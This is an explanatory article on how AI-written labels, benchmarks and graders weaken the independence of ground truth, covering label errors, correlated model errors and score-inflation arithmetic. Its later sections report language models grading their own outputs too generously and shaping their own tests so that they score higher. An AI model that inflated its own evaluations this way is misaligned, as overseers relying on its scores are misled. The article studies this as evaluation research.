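# Erosion of ground truth as labels, benchmarks and references become AI-generated

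## What ground truth is and what makes it independent

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that evaluators treat as correct when they score a system. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) traces the term to remote sensing, where since the 1960s it has meant measurements taken at ground level rather than inferred from a distant instrument. For most of the history of AI, people supplied the answers by sorting photographs into categories, judging the meaning of sentences and writing exam questions. Language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce new text, now do some of this work, and the systems being tested are often language models too. How informative a score is then depends on how independent the ground truth is of the systems being tested.

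### From a photo caption to a score

A test item from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) shows the usual steps. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the corpus from photograph captions in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the system has to decide whether the first makes the second definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

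The raw text here is a caption about a woman in a tan top and jeans who sits on a bench wearing headphones. An online worker who saw the caption but not the photograph added a second sentence: "A woman is listening to music." Four other workers then read the pair and each chose a category. People who make such judgements for a dataset are its annotators, and each judgement is a label. Including the writer's own category, the pair had five labels, three for entailment and two for neutral. Bowman and colleagues accepted any category with at least three of the five labels, so the official label became "entailment".

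The official labels together form the answer key. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring answers. Here the score is the share of a model's answers that match the key, so a model gains a point if it answers "entailment" for the woman with the headphones. The score can show how well a model handles new sentences only if its builders did not train it on the test items. Bowman and colleagues therefore set aside 10,000 pairs for final tests and another 10,000, including the headphones pair, for trial runs during development. No caption appears in more than one part of the dataset. Test data kept from a system in this way are called held-out data.

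Some evaluations use a reference corpus, a body of text such as Wikipedia, instead of an answer key. A grader checks each claim in a model's output against that text.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for the same pair, which was originally labelled "entailment". Ninety-three annotators chose neutral and seven chose entailment, presumably because a person can wear headphones without playing anything. A model that answers "neutral" is still marked wrong. This is not a typical case, because Nie and colleagues deliberately picked pairs on which only three of the original five labels agreed. The majority label changed for about 25% of the 1,514 such pairs from SNLI, or 3.8% of the whole development set. For another pair, about whether a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to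 safety", the 100 new labels split 50 to 50, so more votes would not settle it.

### Errors in human answer keys

Researchers were finding mistakes in famous test sets well before language models were used to make such test sets. The best-known audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), covered ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Its authors used a classifier to flag items whose given label seemed implausible, allowing for how often each category is confused with each of the others. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest test sets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with the given label, and 51% of the reviewed items were errors.

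The average error rate was at least 3.3%. Rates for individual datasets ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. The workers confirmed that 2,916 of these labels, or about 6%, were wrong. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the items that the classifier had not flagged.

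Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models in the two test sets where Northcutt and colleagues tried it. On the mislabelled items, however, larger models agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often. Most of the mistakes were systematic, so a capable model can learn them.

The corrections are themselves majority votes by five people, and they can be unreliable. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker repeated the human checks for nine of the test sets and found that in three of the experiments the majority votes had zero reliability, meaning they were statistically random. The flagged items are hard for people as well as for classifiers, so this is weak evidence about the easier items that make up most of a test set. But it is a reason for some caution about the exact error rates.

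More careful work has since raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set, and about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images also show objects from several categories, although the original labels allow only one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one, also by people, and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Guo also looked at the images that 66 standard classifiers all get "wrong". According to the newer labels, the original label was incorrect for 61% of them.

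Text benchmarks have the same problem. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multi-subject exam for language models, contain errors. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, points out that builders freeze labels at release and later benchmarks copy them, including the mistakes. A few per cent of bad labels did little harm while models were far behind people. When models score near the top of the scale, the remaining errors can decide which one ranks first, as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) argues for the task of picking the right dictionary sense of a word.

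### Constructed answers and hidden disagreement

Högberg and colleagues go further. They argue that every ground truth results from choices about sources, categories and judges, and that other choices would have produced a different one, so a better audit would not uncover a single set of true answers. One of their cases is a classic dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The labels came from a field guide, and whoever compiled the data put mushrooms of unknown edibility into the poisonous class. The dataset no longer shows which ones those were. Another case is a map of the surface of Mars, where the right categories depend on what the map is for. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface into 14 terrain types and reached 74% accuracy. They then regrouped the same pixels into five coarser classes, trained a new model and reached 92%.

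Högberg and colleagues dispute the view that such datasets are simply the best available record of natural facts. They point out that even medical experts disagree with one another, and with their own earlier readings of the same image. This argument is persuasive about categories and borderline cases, but a label can still be plainly wrong once the categories are fixed. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper", but Volkov and colleagues traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake is a sidewinder. It therefore still makes sense to ask where such errors occur.

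When annotators vote on a label, the answer key records only the winner, so a three-to-two split looks the same as a unanimous vote. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, concludes that majority voting treats disagreement as noise when it often reflects real differences between people. In one study it cites, changing the make-up of a panel changed 14% of the verdicts on whether a comment was toxic. The argument is strongest for judgements on which social groups differ, such as toxicity, and much weaker for the identity of a snake. Adding annotators helps to some extent. According to Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, it often takes more than ten per item to capture the range of opinion, although a tester who only wants to know how well a model matches the majority does better to spend the money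 on more items.

### Independence of origin and independence of errors

Using models to help make ground truth can change how its errors relate to the errors of the systems being tested. It cannot spoil a perfect original, because human ground truth always had errors. "Independent" has two meanings here that people easily confuse.

A reference has independence of origin if no model took part in making it. It has independence of errors if it is no more likely to be wrong on items the tested system gets wrong than on other items. Suppose 5% of an answer key is wrong. If its errors are independent of a given model's, the key should also be wrong on about 5% of the items the model truly gets wrong. A higher share means their errors tend to coincide, and when the key and the model give the same wrong answer, that answer is scored as correct.

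Purely human labels can fail the second condition. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, put everyday questions to 142 people and 46 language models. One question asked what happens to a wagon when Ali, who is in it, pushes on it. The wagon stays where it is because the push comes from inside, but people and models alike got this systematically wrong. If those participants had voted on an answer key, it would have contained the models' mistake even though no machine was involved in making it. Carelessness does not seem to explain the errors, because a second group of people tended to repeat theirs when asked the same question again. The overlap varies between models, and the strongest ones were more accurate than the human participants and resembled them less.

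An answer key written by one model can also be independent of the model it is used to test. To estimate label errors in test sets derived from ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues chose two models whose errors they describe as uncorrelated: GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, and SigLIP2-g, which matches images with text. If they are right, SigLIP2-g could write the whole answer key for a test of GPT-5.4, and the key's mistakes would be no more common where GPT-5.4 is mistaken than anywhere else. Uncorrelated errors should not be expected from an arbitrary pair of models, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, found that models' errors are substantially correlated, and more so among the more accurate ones.

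A reference's origin is the same whichever system is being tested, but whether its errors are independent depends on the system. The same answer key can therefore score one model fairly and another too generously. ImageNet's original labels seem to be an example. On single-object images whose original label was kept after relabelling, EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's human labels, gets 97% right and GPT-5.4 gets 81%. On the 2,763 single-object images whose original label was not kept, EVA-02 gets 36% right by the new labels and GPT-5.4 gets 46%. A likely reason is the one *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) gives for a collection of scanned documents, that a model learns the mistaken convention when errors in its training labels are common and all lean the same way.

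The annotators who made the new labels for that comparison could see model predictions as optional hints, and Volkov and colleagues admit that these may have influenced some decisions. The corrected key therefore lacks independence of origin, which could explain some of GPT-5.4's advantage.

The two properties also need different evidence. Good records of how a dataset was made can establish its origin. Checking whether the key's errors coincide with the model's requires a third source of answers that is more reliable than either. Such a source may not exist, and is expensive when it does, so evaluators tend to use origin as a proxy for whether errors coincide.

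### Test leakage and model collapse

Leakage, or contamination, is one of two better-known problems that sound similar to the erosion of ground truth. It occurs when a benchmark's test items get into a model's training data, so that the score reflects recall rather than ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that it has recently become worse. The leaked answer key may be entirely correct and made by humans, but the model has already seen it.

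The other is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained on the output of earlier models. Model collapse concerns a model's training data, while the erosion of ground truth concerns the standard used to evaluate the model. A developer could train a model only on human writing and still score it against an AI-generated answer key.

### How machine output becomes ground truth

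Ground truth loses its independence most directly when a model writes the test questions and their answers, or grades what other models write. Volkov and colleagues warn that when the annotating model is also the one under test, the score may measure agreement with that model's training data instead of real ability. Ground truth can also lose independence when a person decides the final label but sees a model's suggestion first. Munir and colleagues describe a broad shift from labeling data by hand to verifying suggested labels, and report that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree with it.

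On these two routes, the dataset's builders know that a model took part and can disclose it. The other two routes are harder to detect. Annotators paid for their own judgement can pass the task to a chatbot without telling anyone, and the builders will then describe the labels as human. Machine-written text can also enter Wikipedia or the sources it cites, and a grader checking a model's claims against an article cannot easily tell who wrote it.

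## How errors shared with the reference distort a score

A faulty answer key lowers some scores and raises others, depending on how often the model and the key are wrong on the same items. For a task with two possible answers, simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect.

### The arithmetic of a yes/no test

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and its answer key, the reference, is right on 900 of them. Model A is right on 800. If A's errors are independent of the reference's, A is wrong on 20% of the 900 questions the reference gets right and on 20% of the 100 it gets wrong. Both are then right on 720 questions and both wrong on 20. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so A gets credit for those 20 as well. It scores 740 out of 1,000, or 74%, although its true accuracy is 80%.

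Now suppose A's 200 errors include all 100 of the reference's. A is still 80% accurate, but it matches the reference on the 800 questions that both get right and the 100 that both get wrong, so it scores 90%.

What differs between the two cases is the covariance of the errors: the share of items on which both are wrong, minus the share one would expect if the errors were independent. Covariance is zero for independent errors, positive when errors tend to coincide, and negative when they tend to fall on different items. Let a be the model's accuracy, r the reference's accuracy and c the covariance. Both are wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − r) + c of the items. Both are right on a share ar + c, because the total number of errors on each side is fixed, so every extra item that both get wrong leaves one more that both get right. The score is the sum of the two:

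score = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) + 2c

If A's errors are independent of the reference's errors, c is 0 and the score is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If A repeats every reference error, c is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, which raises the score by 16 points to 0.90.

Model B is right on 850 questions, and its errors are independent of the reference's, so it scores 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78. If A repeats all the reference's errors, it scores 12 points higher than B, although B is the better model.

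| Model | True accuracy | Reference errors it repeats (of 100) | Covariance c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20 | 0 | 74% |
| A | 80% | 40 | 0.02 | 78% |
| A | 80% | 50 | 0.03 | 80% |
| A | 80% | 100 | 0.08 | 90% |
| B | 85% | 15 | 0 | 78% |

A scores the same as B once it repeats 40 of the reference's 100 errors. If both models' errors were independent of the reference's, A would score 74% and B 78%, which is the correct order. Independent errors in a reference shrink the gap between two models, here from five points to four, but they do not reverse it as long as the reference is right more than half the time.

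### When a score overstates accuracy

Subtracting a from the formula leaves 2c − (1 − r)(2a − 1), so the score is higher than the true accuracy when c is greater than (1 − r)(2a − 1)/2. For model A, that threshold is 0.1 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.03.

Only the items that the reference gets wrong can distort a score. On each of them, the model wrongly gains a point if it makes the same mistake and wrongly loses one if it answers correctly. On a yes/no test, the score is therefore too high whenever the model repeats more than half of the reference's errors. The score also cannot be off by more than the reference's error rate. A's score has to lie between 70% and 90% with this reference, and would lie between 77% and 83% with one that was 97% accurate.

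Shared errors inflate scores less on questions with more than two possible answers, because two wrong answers can differ. If g is the probability that the model and the reference give the same answer when both are wrong, the score overstates accuracy only if the model is wrong on more than 1/(1 + g) of the items that the reference gets wrong. With four options and wrong answers picked at random, g is one third and the threshold rises from a half to three quarters. If A were wrong on all 100 of the reference's errors, it would score about 83% instead of 90%. On open-ended questions where two wrong answers almost never match, g is close to zero, so failing the same hard items can barely inflate the score.

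However, language models often choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. If A and the reference matched that often when both were wrong (g = 0.6), A would score 86%, and the score would overstate A's accuracy if A was wrong on at least 63 of the reference's 100 errors.

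### Why more raters do not expose a shared error

An evaluator without a trusted reference can find errors by comparing several raters, but only errors on which the raters differ. If every rater answers "yes" to a question whose true answer is "no", the recorded answers look the same as they would if "yes" were correct.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) prove a version of this for pairs of opposite claims in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. A model that accepts both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the claim that it is greater must be wrong about one of them, and we can detect this without an answer key. But if two models both accept only the false claim, they contradict neither themselves nor each other, so their answers don't reveal the error. The best-trained models are the most likely to fail in this way because they rarely contradict themselves.

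Medical statisticians met the same problem decades ago, because doctors often have to assess a new diagnostic test against an older one that also makes mistakes. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a way to estimate the accuracy of both tests at once. Two groups of people take both tests, and the disease must be more common in one group than in the other. Each group supplies three independent proportions (positive on both tests, positive on the first only, positive on the second only). The resulting six equations can determine the six unknowns, which are each test's false positive and false negative rates and the share of people with the disease in each group.

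Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated false negative rates of 3.4% for the older Mantoux test and 3.1% for the newer Tine test. An earlier study, which gave both tests to 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, had found similar rates of 3.0% for Mantoux and 3.3% for Tine.

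The method assumes conditional independence, meaning that an error by one test does not make an error by the other more likely, either among people who have the disease or among people who do not. It also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. Hui and Walter considered conditional independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is harder to defend for the two skin tests in their own example, and the check against cultures covered only the false negatives.

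The assumption often fails in practice. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that two tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or both may miss mild cases. In 1985 the statistician Vacek showed that ignoring such dependence biases the estimates. The direction of the bias matters most for AI evaluation. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated three observers, two of whom tended to make the same mistakes. Those two appeared more accurate than they were, and the independent third appeared less accurate.

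Suppose model A repeats 50 of the reference's 100 errors, while model B's errors are independent of both. A then agrees with the reference on 80% of the questions, B agrees with it on 78%, and A and B agree with each other on 71%. An analyst who assumed that all three made independent errors would fit these figures perfectly with accuracies of 95% for the reference, 84% for A and 81% for B. The true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 85%. If yes and no are equally common as true answers and the errors fall evenly on both, each pattern of votes is as frequent with the shared errors as it would be under the analyst's assumption, so a longer test would not help to tell the two situations apart.

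With two tests and two groups, the data are only enough to estimate the existing unknowns, and adding the covariance leaves no unique solution, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) note in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), classical methods that allow for dependence need at least four different tests. With fewer tests, analysts can use outside knowledge about which ones are likely to fail together. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) adapts this kind of reasoning to language models that grade answers, and allows the reference labels to share the graders' errors. It has to assume that a single factor accounts for all the shared error, an assumption it calls untestable.

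*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found in simulations that ignoring dependence between two tests generally caused little bias, even when an outside factor had a moderate effect on both. This is somewhat reassuring for medical tests, but whether it applies to language models depends on how strongly their errors are related.

### How often language models err together

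Most studies report a correlation, which is the covariance rescaled so that 1 means identical errors and 0 means no relation. The score starts to overstate model A's accuracy when the covariance between A's errors and the reference's passes 0.03, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. A's score overtakes B's at a correlation of about 0.17. These values change with the accuracies involved.

The two large studies from 2025 measured how often models give the same answer, after allowing for their accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used the Helm data and a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. On the leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size agreed more. Accuracy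 was still linked to shared errors after allowing for company, architecture and size. Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, had no publicly stated connection, but they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. If either model had supplied the answer key, the other would have scored almost 100%.

The study then used the most accurate model from each company as the answer key for the rest. Each key overstated the accuracy of weaker models. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as errors wherever the key was wrong.

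Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of the increase. They also report a real case in which an AI grader ranked the worse model first. Qwen2.5-72B graded free-text answers without a key and marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the true accuracy was 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and 51% for Llama-3.1-70B. The grader was far too generous to both, so shared errors are unlikely to be the only cause.

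Errors in a benchmark's answer key could by themselves explain the finding that better models share more errors. If the key is wrong on an item, two accurate models will both give the right answer, and the study will count this as a shared error. As models get stronger, a larger part of their apparent errors comes from the key. Goel and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and Land found errors in its key.

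Models probably also share errors for reasons other than mistakes in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the numerical estimates of 15 small models and found that their average errors on each item correlated at about 0.65 on robust measures. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as suspect, but removing those items changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Gorbett and colleagues included a set of simple, curated statements with almost no label errors, and model errors on that set still correlated at 0.28.

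Forecasting also avoids the problem, because forecasts are scored against what actually happens. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human figures come from other research, and any two sensible forecasters will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

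The most recent models also share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for such judgements. The three models were about 92% accurate, and their errors correlated at 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For five small open-weight models, which were 66% accurate, the correlation was 0.20. The correlation between leading models and small ones was only 0.07.

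With these figures, the formula gives a score of about 94% if one of the three leading models wrote the key and another, with a true accuracy of 92%, took the test. If their errors were independent, the score would be 85%. The distortion is larger on a second dataset, about the safety of responses, where the three models matched the human labels only 71% of the time and their errors correlated at 0.60. A model with that accuracy would score about 84%. Some of the shared errors may reflect a consistent difference of opinion with the human annotators, but the score would still overstate agreement with them.

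Hossain and colleagues did not find the cause of the correlation. It barely changed among leading models on RewardBench when they controlled for item difficulty, as measured by the small models' errors. Training three small models further on preference judgements slightly lowered the correlation between them. Belonging to the same model family does not explain much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs from Nie and colleagues' collection, which has 100 human labels per item. The average correlation was 0.39, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Family matters more in some other settings. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check machine-made labels for online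 shopping, and found a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

Choosing a reference model from another family may therefore reduce the correlation without greatly reducing the number of shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The gain is small because two models that are often wrong will be wrong together fairly often even if their errors are independent. A more accurate reference can reduce shared errors more than a less similar one.

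Correlations between pairs also understate how often a large group of models fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics questions to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 missed the same 17 questions, or about 5%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would miss about 2%. The sample of 17 is small, and a few of those questions may have faulty answer keys. But Chen also proves that groups with the same accuracies and pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member is wrong at once.

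## Test questions, answer keys and grades written by models

Language models can now write a benchmark's questions, supply its answer key, choose which items to keep and grade the answers. An early example is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which used language models to write tests of how language models behave. Researchers have since used the approach for mathematics, translation and other subjects, because existing tests quickly become too easy for new models and human authors are slow and expensive.

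### Where a model can leave its mark

BenchMaker, an automatic method from 2025, starts from a short description of the task. The model lists attributes that a question can have and several possible values for each. For example, one value for the topic could be sports. The model then picks a random combination of values and writes a matching question and its answer. In later steps it corrects its own work, compares conflicting answers and adjusts the difficulty.

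When a model writes a test, its list of topics limits what the test can cover and may lean towards topics on which the model does well. The questions follow the model's usual wording, which could make them easier for that model than for others. The answer key contains the model's mistakes, and self-correction does little to remove those it makes every time. Test builders who drop questions that look too easy or too doubtful often rely on models' answers to identify them, so models also affect which questions remain. If a model grades free-text answers, its own errors and preferences also affect the scores.

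A benchmark with human-written questions can still depend on models at other steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the original tasks, but Google's Gemini models generated many of the pictures, the failures of a panel of models determined which tasks could be included, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers.

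### A model's advantage on its own test

A model's score on its own test says little by itself, because the test may simply be easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, therefore divide the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. They call the result relative performance. Self-bias is the model's relative performance on the benchmark it wrote minus its relative performance on a human-made one:

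self-bias = (own accuracy ÷ reference average, own test) − (own accuracy ÷ reference average, human test)

Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests, and the model gets 60% on the human test and 66% on its own. Its relative performance is 1.00 on the first and 1.10 on the second, so its self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, used BenchMaker to write tests, then took each other's tests. The human benchmarks for comparison were MMLU-Pro and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

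Yuan and colleagues then estimated how much of this came from the wording, the answer key and the choice of questions. To test wording, they had each model rephrase human-written questions and kept the human answer key. To test the answer key, they had each model answer human-written questions. To test the choice of questions, they had each model write its own, which OpenAI's o3-mini then reworded and answered because human annotators would have been too expensive.

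| What the model supplies | Name of the bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Language style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | Question domain | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Everything | Self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts add up to 0.137 and 0.068, each more than the total self-bias, so they overlap. A model-written key alone still produced almost all of the self-bias. The agreement formula predicts a large effect because the same model writes the key and takes the test. The figure for question domain is the least certain, since o3-mini also makes mistakes and may share some of them with the models being tested.

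The human benchmarks were also an imperfect baseline. Some models did relatively worse on almost every model-written test than on the human one. Leakage may explain this, since a statistical check found signs that two of the seven models had seen MATH and four had seen MMLU-Pro. A model that has seen the human test looks worse on any new test by comparison, which makes its measured self-bias too low and that of the other models too high. Model-written tests have a real advantage here because their questions are new.

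### What mixing several writers repairs

Silencer is also the name of a remedy in which several models write the test together. They pool their lists of topics, and a randomly chosen model rewords each question. The model writing a question compares its answer with the other models' answers before settling on one. The method then combines the models' tests, taking more questions from the tests whose results agree best with the pooled results.

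In mathematics, the changes to individual questions reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests in equal shares reduced it to 0.022, and the weighting reduced it to 0.014. The correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on the human benchmark rose from 0.79 to 0.94. Yuan and colleagues report that, on average across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, this correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

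Most of the gain thus came from dilution. If seven models write equal shares of a test, only a seventh of the questions are any one model's own. By o3-mini's judgement, label accuracy rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, which leaves about one label in nine wrong.

Self-bias as defined here also does not reveal errors that all the models share. If the pooled key repeats a mistake that every model makes, all the scores rise together, and the increase largely cancels out when each score is divided by the average. Using several models to write a test makes it fairer between them, but all their scores can still be too high.

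### Translation tests and low diversity

When a model writes a translation test, it supplies the texts and a grader scores the translations, so there is no answer key in the usual sense. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used this setting in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* to separate the effect of the test data from that of the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, mostly in languages with little online text, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English.

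The study ranks the three translations of each text and measures a model's bias as the difference between its average rank on its own benchmark and its average rank on the other two. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of the test data by scoring the results with a separate translation metric, and the effect of the grader by having each model grade translations of human-written texts.

| Advantage in places | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
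|---|---|---|---|
| Own test data only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Own grading only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When a model both generated the test data and did the grading, it ranked itself first in all three cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The combined figures are larger than those for test data alone, but only Claude's is clearly larger than the figure for grading alone, and GPT-4.1's is smaller. The grading figures come from a separate breakdown with slightly different averages for test data, so small differences between the rows mean little. The "true" rank here is only the opinion of the other two models.

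A model gained the most from writing the test data when its texts were repetitive. Each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed and the model had been told to vary them. About 22% of Gemini's texts heavily repeated the same phrases, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. A model also translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did.

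Xu and colleagues then compared the 50 most varied texts from each model with the 50 least varied. The advantage from test data fell from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and disappeared for Claude. The advantage also nearly disappeared in the opposite direction, when the models wrote in English, where all three produce varied prose. In a second experiment with chatbot prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias in English or Korean, but GPT-4.1 still gained about 0.2 places in both languages.

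Asking Gemini for a reference translation along with each text made its Bemba texts much easier to translate, lowering the average error score from 8.5 to 2.7. The model probably avoids sentences it cannot translate well. People who write exams might also avoid questions they cannot answer well, but unlike the model, they are not usually tested on what they wrote.

### When agreement on the ranking is enough

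The usual defence of model-written tests is that they rank systems much as human-written tests do, and there is decent evidence for this. Even without Silencer, scores on BenchMaker's tests correlated at 0.65 to 0.79 with scores on human benchmarks. In the translation study, the three leading models all ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third among three weaker open models.

Someone choosing between systems may need only the ranking. The ranking is most trustworthy when the systems differ widely in quality and none is related to the model that wrote or graded the test. Xu and colleagues consider a leading model reliable for comparing much weaker open models, but they found substantial bias when the leading models ranked each other.

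A high overall correlation can hide a large error for one system. For example, ten systems might have true accuracies of 50%, 55% and so on up to 95%. If the system at 70% wrote the test and gains 11 points from doing so, it moves from sixth place to fourth, past two better systems, but the rank correlation with the true order is still 0.96. The test's builder could reasonably report excellent agreement with human tests, even though the test is wrong about how that system compares with its closest rivals, which is the comparison its developer cares about.

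Correlation also does not measure the level of the scores. Adding five points to every system's score does not change the ranking, so a claim that a system is 95% accurate or has passed a safety threshold requires correct reference answers, not just agreement on rankings.

### Self-preference in grading

Self-preference is a model grader's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied it in news summaries. Human readers chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and over Llama 2's in 63%, but GPT-4 favoured its own summaries much more strongly than the human readers did.

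GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy, an ability known as self-recognition. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to become better or worse at this, and found that the models' preference for their own text increased roughly linearly with the ability. They hypothesised that models favour a text because they recognise it as their own. They tested other explanations, for example by training the models on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels, but acknowledged that a correlation could not prove the hypothesis.

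Much of the self-preference measured in such studies may be ordinary grading error. A model that cannot answer a question is probably also bad at judging answers to it, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the grader's own answer was worse than a competitor's, replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse, and had the grader choose again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

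Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. In a rerun of the summary experiment, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than an inferior one by another model. That result is based on fewer than 200 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior. Some self-preference remained on other tasks. On MMLU questions it had answered incorrectly, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own answer a 65% chance of being better, 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. It showed no self-preference on mathematics problems.

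This changes the explanation more than the effect on scores. If a grader is unreliable on the questions its own model gets wrong, that model can receive undeserved points on all of them, while another model can benefit only on the ones it also gets wrong. The grader's own model therefore tends to score too high, even if the grader treats every wrong answer alike.

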